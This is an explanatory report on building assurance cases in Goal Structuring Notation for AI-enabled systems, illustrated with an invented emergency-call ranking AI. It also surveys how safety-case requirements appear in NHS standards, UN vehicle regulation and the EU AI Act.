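# Assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation for AI-enabled systems: from legal requirement to engineering evidence

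## What an assurance case is and why learned software needs one

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a defined use and environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Safety cases came first, and most of what people know about assurance cases comes from writing safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, military aircraft and offshore oil platforms. Developers of the most capable AI models have recently adopted the idea too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it.

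An assurance case has a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. The evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, analyses or experience in service, and the argument is an explanation of why that evidence is enough to believe the claim. The main claim is usually too broad for any one piece of evidence to settle, so the writer keeps splitting it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used way of drawing this structure.

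Kelly (2003), who developed much of the method at the University of York, defines a safety case in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* as an argument for acceptable safety in a particular context. He explains that safety can only be "acceptable" because absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to argue that the risk is tolerable by some stated standard. Context matters because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly, and he gives the example of a house brick.

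### An invented example: ranking emergency calls

The following system and its figures are invented. An emergency service takes 400,000 calls a year, of which 8,000 concern critical patients. An AI ranks each call by urgency, and a human dispatcher sees this ranking on screen and decides which call gets help first. The safety claim is that the AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent, or at most 80 calls a year.

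A real threshold would need a justification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a step-by-step method for building safety cases for machine learning, lists possible sources: the performance of an existing system, accepted standards, and the judgement of experts and users. Existing performance matters a good deal here. If dispatchers working unaided already misjudge fewer than 80 of the 8,000 critical calls, a system that misjudges 1% of them would be a step backwards, however good the evidence for that figure.

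The provider is the company that develops the AI or places it on the market, and the deployer is the emergency service that uses it; both terms come from the EU AI Act. An assessor independent of both examines the case. Where EU law requires an outside assessor, that organisation is called a notified body. The regulator is the public authority with the legal power to demand changes or stop the use. In the older safety-case industries, a single company ran the installation and knew it best. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), written by an Australian offshore safety official, gives this as the reason the operator must write the case. For the call ranker, neither the provider nor the deployer can write the whole case alone, because the knowledge is split between them. The provider knows how it trained the AI, and the deployer knows how callers talk and how dispatchers work at night.

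### How a case differs from the documents it cites

Suppose the provider's test report shows that the AI's ranking agrees with that of experienced clinicians on 98% of calls, and that critical calls make up 2% of the total. The AI could reach 98% and still get every critical call wrong, so the figure alone does not support the safety claim. A better report would count the errors among critical calls alone, but a reader would still need some reason, beyond the test results, to think that the recorded calls resemble next winter's calls.

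A risk assessment lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and records the measures against it. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case must rest on this work, because without it the case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic rubber stamp. But an entry such as "dispatcher reviews every ranking" is only an assertion that a measure is in place. The further claim that a tired dispatcher with a queue of calls will catch the errors needs its own evidence.

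A completed checklist shows that somebody carried out the listed steps. Any sensible checklist rests on an argument that these steps lead to a safe product, though the people ticking the boxes may never see it. For example, DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, left this argument implicit. NASA researchers had to construct the assurance case afterwards, in a report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

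A technical file, the set of documents a provider assembles to show that a product meets the law, can contain all of these papers without explaining how they connect. Kelly had reviewed real safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost no explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He also warned that a company can have a document called the Safety Case, with all the expected headings, without having a safety case. People use the term loosely. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), applies it to the whole body of documentation, but also expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

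Unlike the other documents, the assurance case gives the reasons why the evidence supports the conclusion. Those reasons may be bad. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. But writing the reasons down lets an assessor challenge them.

### From reactor licences to a notation

British nuclear licensing gave the safety case its first legal footing. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* provided for site licences, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice itself to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Chemical plants came next. Wilkinson traces their requirements from the 1974 Flixborough explosion, which killed 28 people, and the 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy to a European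 directive and then to British regulations of 1984, which required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore oil industry remained outside these developments until the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

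None of this settled how to write the argument down, and most authors used prose. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial case that has so many cross-references it is almost unreadable. Researchers at York began work on GSN in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue in practice. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, dates the addition of reusable argument patterns to 1997 and Kelly's full method to 1998. Users from industry and universities agreed on a common standard in 2011.

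### The semantic gap

The engineers who developed these methods worked mostly with valves, relays and hand-written code. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, describe such functions in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

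The specification of a conventional program for ranking emergency calls would contain sentences such as "if the caller reports that the patient is not breathing, rank the call as critical". A programmer turns that sentence into a few lines of code, a reviewer checks the code against the sentence, and a tester runs cases that exercise the code. Engineers call this traceability. The V-model, the usual scheme for developing safety software, depends on it because each requirement must lead to an identifiable part of the system.

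The learned ranker has no such lines. The provider collects past calls, each with the ranking it should have had, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match those rankings. Nobody writes down the right output for every possible call or can point to the numbers that deal with patients who have stopped breathing. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) call this lack of a concrete input-output specification the semantic gap in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (homologation means official approval of a product type). An engineer who discovers that the AI misranks callers with a strong accent has no faulty line to correct. Retraining may fix this but may also change the ranking of calls that the AI used to get right.

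The term originally had a wider meaning. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use it for the gap between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They attribute this gap to surroundings too varied and changeable to describe in advance, the system's complexity, and the transfer to the system of judgements that people used to make without written rules.

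Their medical case study is close to the dispatcher's situation. AI Clinician is an advisory system for treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its designers want the patient to recover, but they could only specify movement towards states with a higher score. The two can differ when the record is incomplete. Some fluid losses are missing from the electronic record, so the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The doctor makes the final decision, but Burton and colleagues expect that busy doctors may come to accept the advice without question, and a dispatcher might do the same.

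Specifications have always fallen short of intentions, as Burton and colleagues concede. The conventional program above would also fail a caller who says only that her husband has gone blue and is making a snoring noise. With written code, though, engineers could at least show that the program did what the specification required. In machine learning, the provider supplies examples in place of rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because somebody now has to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention. This seems right, and it is the main reason learned software needs an explicit argument.

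Engineers can still set requirements for a learned model's output. Hawkins and colleagues start from the need for a car 50 metres from a crossing to identify the pedestrians on or near it. They turn this into a requirement that the box the model produces around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. The 1% claim for the call ranker similarly limits how often the AI may be wrong across thousands of calls, without specifying the right answer for any one of them. Reviewers cannot confirm this claim by reading code, so they need data, tests, and an argument that the data and tests apply to the calls the service will actually receive.

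Even this partial kind of specification is hard to produce. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) describes a persistent "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unwritten expectations. It proposes that large general-purpose AI models draft candidate requirements, which formal checks, evidence and human reviewers would then confirm or reject.

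### Certification by prescribed steps

Much safety law prescribes specific precautions. Wilkinson quotes British regulations of 1965 that required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a power press after its tools were set and before it was used. Many people credit those rules, backed by active inspectors, with a steep fall in accidents. Prescription can work well when the machine is familiar and its dangers are known.

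Software standards adopted the same idea. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions in electronic systems, uses safety integrity levels, which express how much risk a function must remove. For each level, tables in the standard list the measures a developer must apply at each step, and an assessor checks that the developer applied them. Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as a third party's argument that a system meeting them is safe to some degree. For software, that inference relies on long experience with written code.

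*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI research project, judges the tables of prescribed measures in safety standards insufficient for safety functions that use AI. A function that adapts to its situation can meet its specification and still be unsafe in a case that nobody foresaw. The standards also define no metrics for how effective a safety measure is, so a developer who replaces a prescribed measure has no agreed way to show that the replacement is as effective.

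*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites an assessment in which about 40% of automotive software safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models. By that count more than half still did, and the conventional code around a learned component still needs them. But regulators have been slow to replace the methods that don't apply. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report published in June 2026 on research done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In Europe, Locherer and colleagues find that notified bodies lack the kind of accepted, systematic approach they have for conventional software.

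Their answer is that the developer should argue that the remaining risk is tolerable for this technology in this use. British law imposed much the same requirement on offshore operators after Piper Alpha. The assessor's job is harder, because judging an argument takes more than checking a list, and Habli and colleagues, who work in the field, admit that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases deliver. But for a component with no specification to trace, a list alone leaves open the central question of whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

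The argument also has to hold after release, when conditions change. Drift is a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes earlier evidence less applicable. For example, callers may describe the symptoms of a new illness in words that hardly occur in the training data. An audit log automatically records the system's inputs, outputs, versions and events while it is in use. An override record shows that a person rejected or changed an output, with the time, the reason and, where known, the result. If a dispatcher moves a call from the bottom of the AI's list to the top and the ambulance crew finds a patient in cardiac arrest, the override record may be the first sign that the AI has made one of the 80 errors allowed for the year.

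## Goal Structuring Notation: its symbols, its links and what a diagram asserts

An override record can count against an assurance case only if somebody knows which claim it bears on. Goal Structuring Notation shows these connections by giving each claim, item of evidence and step of reasoning its own symbol and linking the symbols with arrows. The core notation has six elements and two kinds of arrow. Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard, from May 2021 and still the latest in mid-2026, also includes symbols for counter-arguments and for arguments about confidence.

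### The elements and the arrows

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as one full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, or a reference to it |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
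| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for choosing a goal or strategy, or for wording it that way |

The SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions that support it, or from a strategy to the goals beneath it. The InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Both point away from the claim, so a reader who starts at the top and follows the solid heads ends up at the evidence. A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has knowingly left the argument unfinished there.

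One element can have several parents, so a single test report may support two different claims. This makes a diagram harder to check than a simple tree (*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, 2026). But the arrows must never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. For example, the provider might argue that the AI is accurate because it agrees with the labels on the recorded calls, and that the labels are correct because they agree with the AI. Both claims could be false, and a reader could not tell from the argument.

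Contexts and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they belong to. If a context limits the top goal to calls in English, every claim below it is about calls in English too. The author does not need to repeat the limit, and nothing lower down may contradict it. A justification applies only to its own element, because it explains why the author chose a claim without changing what the claim means.

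Engineers disagree about what a context element asserts. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes three readings that Patrick Graydon of NASA examined. If a context element refers to a description of the control room, one reader may see a claim that the real control room matches the description, and another may see only extra information. Graydon prefers to treat it only as a definition of the words "control room". On his reading, nobody has claimed that the real room matches the description, and an assessor who assumes otherwise will not ask for evidence that it does.

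### What an arrow asserts

If SupportedBy arrows run from one goal to two others, the author is asserting that the two lower goals, if true, are together sufficient to establish the upper one, though neither has to be sufficient by itself. An arrow from a goal to a solution means the author is asserting that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. These are strong assertions, and the arrows do not show that they are true.

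A strategy adds nothing to the logic. The working group advises that an author should be able to delete every strategy from a diagram without breaking the argument. This is not possible if strategies contain claims, and those claims are then left unsupported. If a goal has two strategies beneath it, the author needs both lines of argument and cannot treat them as alternatives.

### The top of the call ranker's case

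The standard sets out six steps, which Kelly devised, for building a diagram from the top down. Step 1 is to state the top goal, which for the call ranker is that it is acceptably safe to use in the control room. The 1% claim belongs a level below, because an AI that misranked 1% of critical calls could still be unsafe if dispatchers trusted it blindly. Starting with the 1% claim would be what the working group calls "jumping ahead", because the diagram would then leave out the argument that this claim supports the real objective.

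Step 2 is to give the reader what they need to interpret the goal, here a context that refers to a description of the system in operation. The author can leave "acceptably safe" undefined at this point, because the rest of the diagram has to show what it means. In step 3 the author asks what would convince a reader and chooses a strategy, in this case an argument over hazards. Step 4 is to state the basis for the strategy, here the log of identified hazards and an assumption about staffing. In step 5 the author writes the goals that the strategy requires, then repeats the process from step 1 for each of them until a goal is simple enough for evidence to support directly. Step 6 is to cite that evidence.

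The result looks like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

- G1 (goal): The call ranker is acceptably safe to use in the control room.
  - C1 (context): Operating description of the call ranker
  - S1 (strategy): Argument over the identified hazards, at release and in later use
    - C2 (context): Hazard log
    - A1 (assumption): A dispatcher is at every screen whenever the service takes calls.
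    - G2 (goal, undeveloped): The hazard log contains every credible hazard of the call ranker.
    - G3 (goal): The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent.
      - J1 (justification): Dispatchers working without the AI misjudge at least 1% of critical calls.
      - G4 (goal): The AI met the 1% limit in the acceptance test on recorded calls.
        - Sn1 (solution): Acceptance test report, results for critical calls
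      - G5 (goal, undeveloped): The recorded calls represent the calls that the service will receive.
    - G6 (goal, undeveloped): Dispatcher review reduces the risk from misranked critical calls to a tolerable level.
    - G7 (goal, undeveloped): Monitoring reveals drift before G3 or G6 stops being true.

J1 explains the choice of 1%, but it is also a factual claim that the service would have to check by measuring its dispatchers' performance. If an assessor doubts J1, the author can replace it with a goal and argue for that goal in full. Sn1 refers to one part of the test report so that the reader does not have to search the whole document for the relevant result.

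Authors often reach the bottom of a diagram and find that the evidence does not cover the claim. Suppose all the recorded calls were in English. The author has to limit G4 to calls in English, then work back up the diagram, adding the same limit to G3 and probably to G1. The service must then decide how to handle calls in other languages. A provider that already has test reports can also build the diagram upwards from the evidence. The working group recommends this only to experienced authors, because it takes skill to see which claims the evidence supports and how they might combine.

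### Must the reasoning be deductive?

In its advice to reviewers, the working group describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. It warns against chasing "an unattainable deductive argument", in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The definition of the SupportedBy arrow still sounds deductive, since the lower goals are supposed to be sufficient for the upper one.

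Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wants a stricter rule. He separates evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim, from reasoning steps, which go from claims to a broader claim. Evidence about the real world is always imperfect, so a reviewer has to judge whether it is strong enough. In a reasoning step, he argues, the reviewer should have to decide only whether the claims, if true, guarantee the broader one.

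Rushby's main argument is that nobody can measure the doubt in an inductive step. If the lower claims do not fully establish the upper one, some premise must be missing. An author who knows the missing premise should add it, which makes the step deductive, but one who doesn't know it cannot say how much it matters. Rushby also thinks that inductive steps tempt authors to add extra claims just in case, because they cannot tell when they have enough.

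The call ranker's diagram has a gap of this kind. The hazard log might include a frozen screen that goes on showing an old ranking. Every goal under S1 could be true while the service had no safeguard at all against that hazard. A reviewer who accepts inductive steps might let this pass as a small remaining doubt, but Rushby's rule obliges the author to add another goal under S1:

- G8 (goal, undeveloped): The service controls every other hazard in the log to a tolerable level.

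The step from G4 and G5 to G3 is harder to repair. An AI with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass a test on 300 critical calls by luck about one time in three, even if the calls were representative. To make the step deductive, the author would have to rewrite G4 as a claim about the AI's true error rate on calls of this kind. The doubt about luck would then fall on the step from the test report to G4, where statistics can deal with it. But this fits badly with the working group's advice that the lowest goal should state a property of the evidence itself.

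One objection Rushby considers is that deductive steps may be very hard to write. He answers that this may reflect the true difficulty of the job, and that authors are free to choose convenient sub-claims, much as mathematicians choose lemmas. A deeper objection, from the philosophy of science, is that perhaps no claim about the physical world follows strictly from any others. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature unless something unyielding encases part of it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and nobody can complete the list of exceptions. Rushby replies that calling every step inductive for this reason gives reviewers nothing to act on, whereas they can challenge an author's claim that the listed conditions are the only ones that matter.

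He calls his proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible. *PLACIDUS* (2024), which covers assurance cases for families of related products, treats strategies as logical steps of this kind but concedes that checking them formally takes a lot of effort. The notation does not settle the dispute, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes the notation's semantics as "largely informal". Rushby's question seems worth asking at every step, even where the author cannot answer yes, because it helps reviewers find omissions like the frozen screen.

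### Two common errors

The working group bases its list of common errors on experience with real diagrams. Misuse of context is among them. A hurried author might draw this:

- G3 (goal): The AI ranks no more than 1% of critical calls as non-urgent.
  - C3 (context): Acceptance test report

The test report is evidence for the claim, whereas a context only helps the reader interpret it. In this drawing, G3 has no support, and nobody has asserted that the report is sufficient. Deleting C3 and citing the report as a solution, as Sn1 does in the full diagram, would correct this. Authors also put assumptions into context elements. If A1 were a context, a reader could take it for a description of normal staffing and miss how much of the case depends on it.

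Another error is the leap of faith, where the author sees a connection that the reader cannot:

- G6 (goal): Dispatcher review reduces the risk from misranked critical calls to a tolerable level.
  - Sn2 (solution): Screen design document

The author knows that the screen has a button for changing a ranking and thinks the rest is obvious. But the button helps only if a dispatcher looks at the calls near the bottom of the list and notices that one of them is wrong. The remedy is to add the missing goals as stepping stones:

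- G6 (goal): Dispatcher review reduces the risk from misranked critical calls to a tolerable level.
  - G9 (goal, undeveloped): Dispatchers look at low-ranked calls while there is still time to help the patient.
  - G10 (goal, undeveloped): Dispatchers recognise critical calls that the AI has misranked.
  - G11 (goal): The screen lets a dispatcher change any ranking.
    - Sn2 (solution): Screen design document, section on changing a ranking

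The design document now supports only a claim about the design. The reader can also see that the case does not yet include evidence about what dispatchers do, which is the harder part of G6.

### Patterns and modules

Large cases often use the same form of argument many times. Under G8, for example, each hazard will need a claim that the service controls it, a list of the ways the system could contribute to it, and evidence about each way. A pattern is a reusable argument with placeholders for the details, such as "The service controls hazard {X} to a tolerable level". Symbols on the arrows show which parts the author should repeat, which are optional and where the author has a choice. In an example from the working group, one pattern covers both the brake software and the fuel software of an aircraft. A table lists the details that fill the placeholders, including three hazards for the brakes,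 such as overrunning the runway, and two for the fuel.

A pattern needs a written description of its purpose, the conditions in which it applies and the work that remains after using it. Without this, an author can fill in every placeholder correctly and still have an argument that does not suit the system. Rushby notes that the conditions in which a pattern applies are harder to state for a whole argument than for a single step. He still favours shared patterns because many experts can examine them, whereas only the developers and the regulator may read a one-off case. The AMLAS method includes patterns for machine learning.

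Modules divide a case between different owners. The provider would write the argument under G3 and the emergency service the argument under G6. Each module has an interface, which lists the goals it offers to other modules, the goals that other modules must support, and the contexts and assumptions that apply to both. The service can then put an "away goal" in its own diagram, which repeats the provider's claim word for word and names the module that contains the argument. The provider may keep the rest of its module private to protect its intellectual property. But an assessor who sees only the interface cannot judge the argument, so the assessor of the call ranker would need fuller access than the service has.

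An author who uses an away goal also asserts that the conditions on both sides are consistent. The working group gives the example of a claim that must hold seven days a week, with a supporting argument that covers only Monday to Friday. The provider might similarly have tested the AI only on daytime calls, while the service needs G3 to hold at night and on holidays too. The service could not then rely on the provider's argument, even if it were faultless for daytime calls. To catch such mismatches, the two parties can write a contract, as a table or a small GSN argument, that records which goals match, whether the contexts are compatible and whether the support is sufficient. Rushby was not convinced in 2015 that GSN's modules took care of all the necessary details. Version 3 has since developed this part of the notation, but people still have to find the mismatches.

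### Claims-Arguments-Evidence and SACM

The other widely used notation for assurance cases is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the firm Adelard developed. Its three elements correspond roughly to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions, but its arrows run upwards from the evidence to the claim.

The bigger difference between GSN and CAE is in how people use them. Rushby says CAE puts more weight on justifying each step, so the text in an argument element can be long, while GSN relies more on the structure of the diagram. GSN also allows an author to break a goal into sub-goals without a strategy. Rushby dislikes this because different readers may supply different reasoning for the missing step.

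CAE has standard building blocks for single steps in an argument. One of them, substitution, is for arguing that a claim about one system also holds for an equivalent system. A provider that had retrained the call ranker might want to use it to carry over the old test results. The provider would first have to show that the two versions are equivalent in the ways that matter, which would probably take new tests anyway, since retraining can change rankings that used to be right.

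The Object Management Group, a standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a common data model that lets software tools exchange cases written in different notations. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives a translation for each GSN element. Goals, assumptions and justifications all become claims, with a label to show whether the author asserts the claim, assumes it or treats it as an axiom. A context becomes an axiomatic claim if it explains something and a reference if it points to a document, so the author has to decide which was meant. A strategy, which in GSN sits between a goal and its sub-goals, becomes a note on the link that joins them.

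## Which laws require an assurance case and which require only documentation

Most laws that apply to AI don't require a safety case, and the few that require companies to produce one generally let its author choose the notation. The EU AI Act requires a long list of documents that an assurance case could organise. Other laws set only a general duty to avoid harm, so the company has to work out how to show that it has done enough.

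### Laws that require a safety case by name

England's National Health Service has had safety standards for health software since 2009. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. NHS England publishes both as information standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* calls them mandatory. The current versions, DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, date from 2018. The manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a Clinical Safety Case Report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers require these documents to be good enough for the buyer to make its own informed risk assessment.

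If the emergency service were an English ambulance trust, the provider would write a safety case for the call ranker under DCB0129, and the trust would write another for its own control room under DCB0160. This division suits what each organisation knows, though NHS organisations' compliance in practice may differ. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports that the review began with 11 focus groups in 2025 and that a public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The 2018 versions apply until NHS England replaces them.

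Vehicle regulators have gone further. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. It covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, as well as light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a regulation built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. No affordable set of track tests could cover everything a driverless car will meet on the road. In a March session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more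 on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals, countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so No. 185 cannot enter into force before late December 2026. The drafting group also wrote a parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR), which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a "comprehensive safety case" among the GTR's requirements. But the GTR binds manufacturers only in countries that write it into domestic law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains.

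Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It requires an assessment of the manufacturer's "safety concept" and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, which together cover much of what a safety case covers.

In British defence, the requirement for a safety case usually comes from a contract. Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to supply a safety case, and many of the definitions engineers use today come from it. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on "dependable AI". It is internal policy, not legislation, so it binds the ministry's own people directly and suppliers only through their contracts.

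In all these fields, someone outside the company receives the assurance case and must make a decision based on it. For health software, this is the trust that wants to use the product; for vehicles, the approval authority; and for weapons, the military customer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not mention assurance cases. It puts most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or medical device, or because Annex III lists its use. One listed use, evaluating and classifying emergency calls, closely matches what the call ranker does, so the call ranker falls under the Act.

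A provider can keep its system out of the high-risk category by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. That argument would be weak for the call ranker, even though the dispatcher is free to ignore its ranking, because the system affects who gets an ambulance first. National authorities can ask to see the documentation.

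The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted the regulation because Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal dates it 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

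If the provider releases the call ranker before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Until then, each time the provider retrained the AI, it would have to decide whether it had significantly changed the design.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text. The main duties of the provider are as follows:

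| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, evaluate and control risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| 11 | Write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
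| 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17 | Run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing and data |
| 72 | Monitor the system after release, following a written plan |

Annex IV sets out the technical documentation under nine headings, including a general description of the system, its design and development, the test procedures and signed test reports, the risk management system, changes over the system's life and the monitoring plan. Nearly all of this is description. Only the heading on performance metrics directly requires a justification, because the provider has to explain why the metrics are appropriate for this particular system. A provider that reported only the 98%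 agreement with clinicians would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

Article 11 sets a higher standard than the list in Annex IV. The provider must write the documentation so as to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the requirements. Accurate descriptions demonstrate compliance only when someone explains how they fit together, so a provider who takes "demonstrate" seriously will write some kind of argument. But the Act does not require the provider to set out that argument, and a provider could fill in all nine Annex IV headings without doing so.

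The 2026 amendment makes this more likely for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and a new category of slightly larger ones, may supply the Annex IV material on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The European Union reasonably wanted to reduce the burden on these companies, but explanations are an obvious thing to cut from a short form.

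### Who would read the call ranker's case?

The Act has two main procedures for conformity assessment. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, then confirms that the development process and the monitoring match the documentation. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and registers the system in an EU database. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for further tests or carry them out itself, and decides whether to issue a certificate.

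Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can require a notified body. The call ranker's provider therefore does its own assessment.

If the provider writes an excellent assurance case anyway, its own staff will read it. The emergency service will get the instructions for use, but the Act gives it no right to the technical documentation. The EU database contains only summary information. The market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, can demand the documentation and the data sets but does not have to examine them before release. If the provider had built the ranker on its own general-purpose AI model, this authority would be the Commission's AI Office. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get the documents, but since the amendment they have to request them through the market surveillance authority.

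The first outsider to read the assurance case could therefore be an official investigating a death, which is late for a system meant to keep deaths below a threshold. The provider must report a death that the AI may have caused within ten days of learning about it, and the authority would probably want the documents then.

The answer changes if the call ranker is also a medical device, which depends largely on the medical purpose the provider claims for it. EU medical device law requires a notified body for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The 2026 amendment clarifies that a system covered by both such product law and Annex III follows the product law's procedure. So two providers could sell very similar rankers, one described as patient triage and the other as call management, and only the first might have to show its documents to an outside assessor before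 release.

The emergency service can make access to the provider's assurance case a condition of purchase rather than rely on the Act. It has good reason to do so. A public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and no one can argue that dispatchers will catch the AI's errors unless they know which errors it tends to make.

### Harmonised standards

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties mainly because harmonised standards were not ready, though it also cited the slow appointment of national authorities. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical steps. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to show why the system still does not meet the requirement.

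The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC published the first of the AI Act standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026. Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. CEN and CENELEC have also been working on standards for risk management, data quality, bias, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

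The quality management standard supports Article 17, which concerns the company's procedures. A provider that follows it can show that somebody plans the tests, reviews the results and keeps the records, but this is no evidence that the AI misranks fewer than 1% of critical calls. Articles 9 to 15 cover that question. Where a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, Annex IV requires a detailed description of how it met the requirements by other means. An assurance case would be most useful in this situation, because the provider cannot rely on anyone else's reasoning about why its measures are enough.

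Missing standards also affect who assesses the product. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must be involved.

### Machinery

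Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a notified body must always assess certain listed machines and components. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An example might be a camera system that learns to recognise a hand near a saw blade and stops the saw. It is debatable whether the wording covers a model that the manufacturer trains once and never updates, since such a model does not evolve in use.

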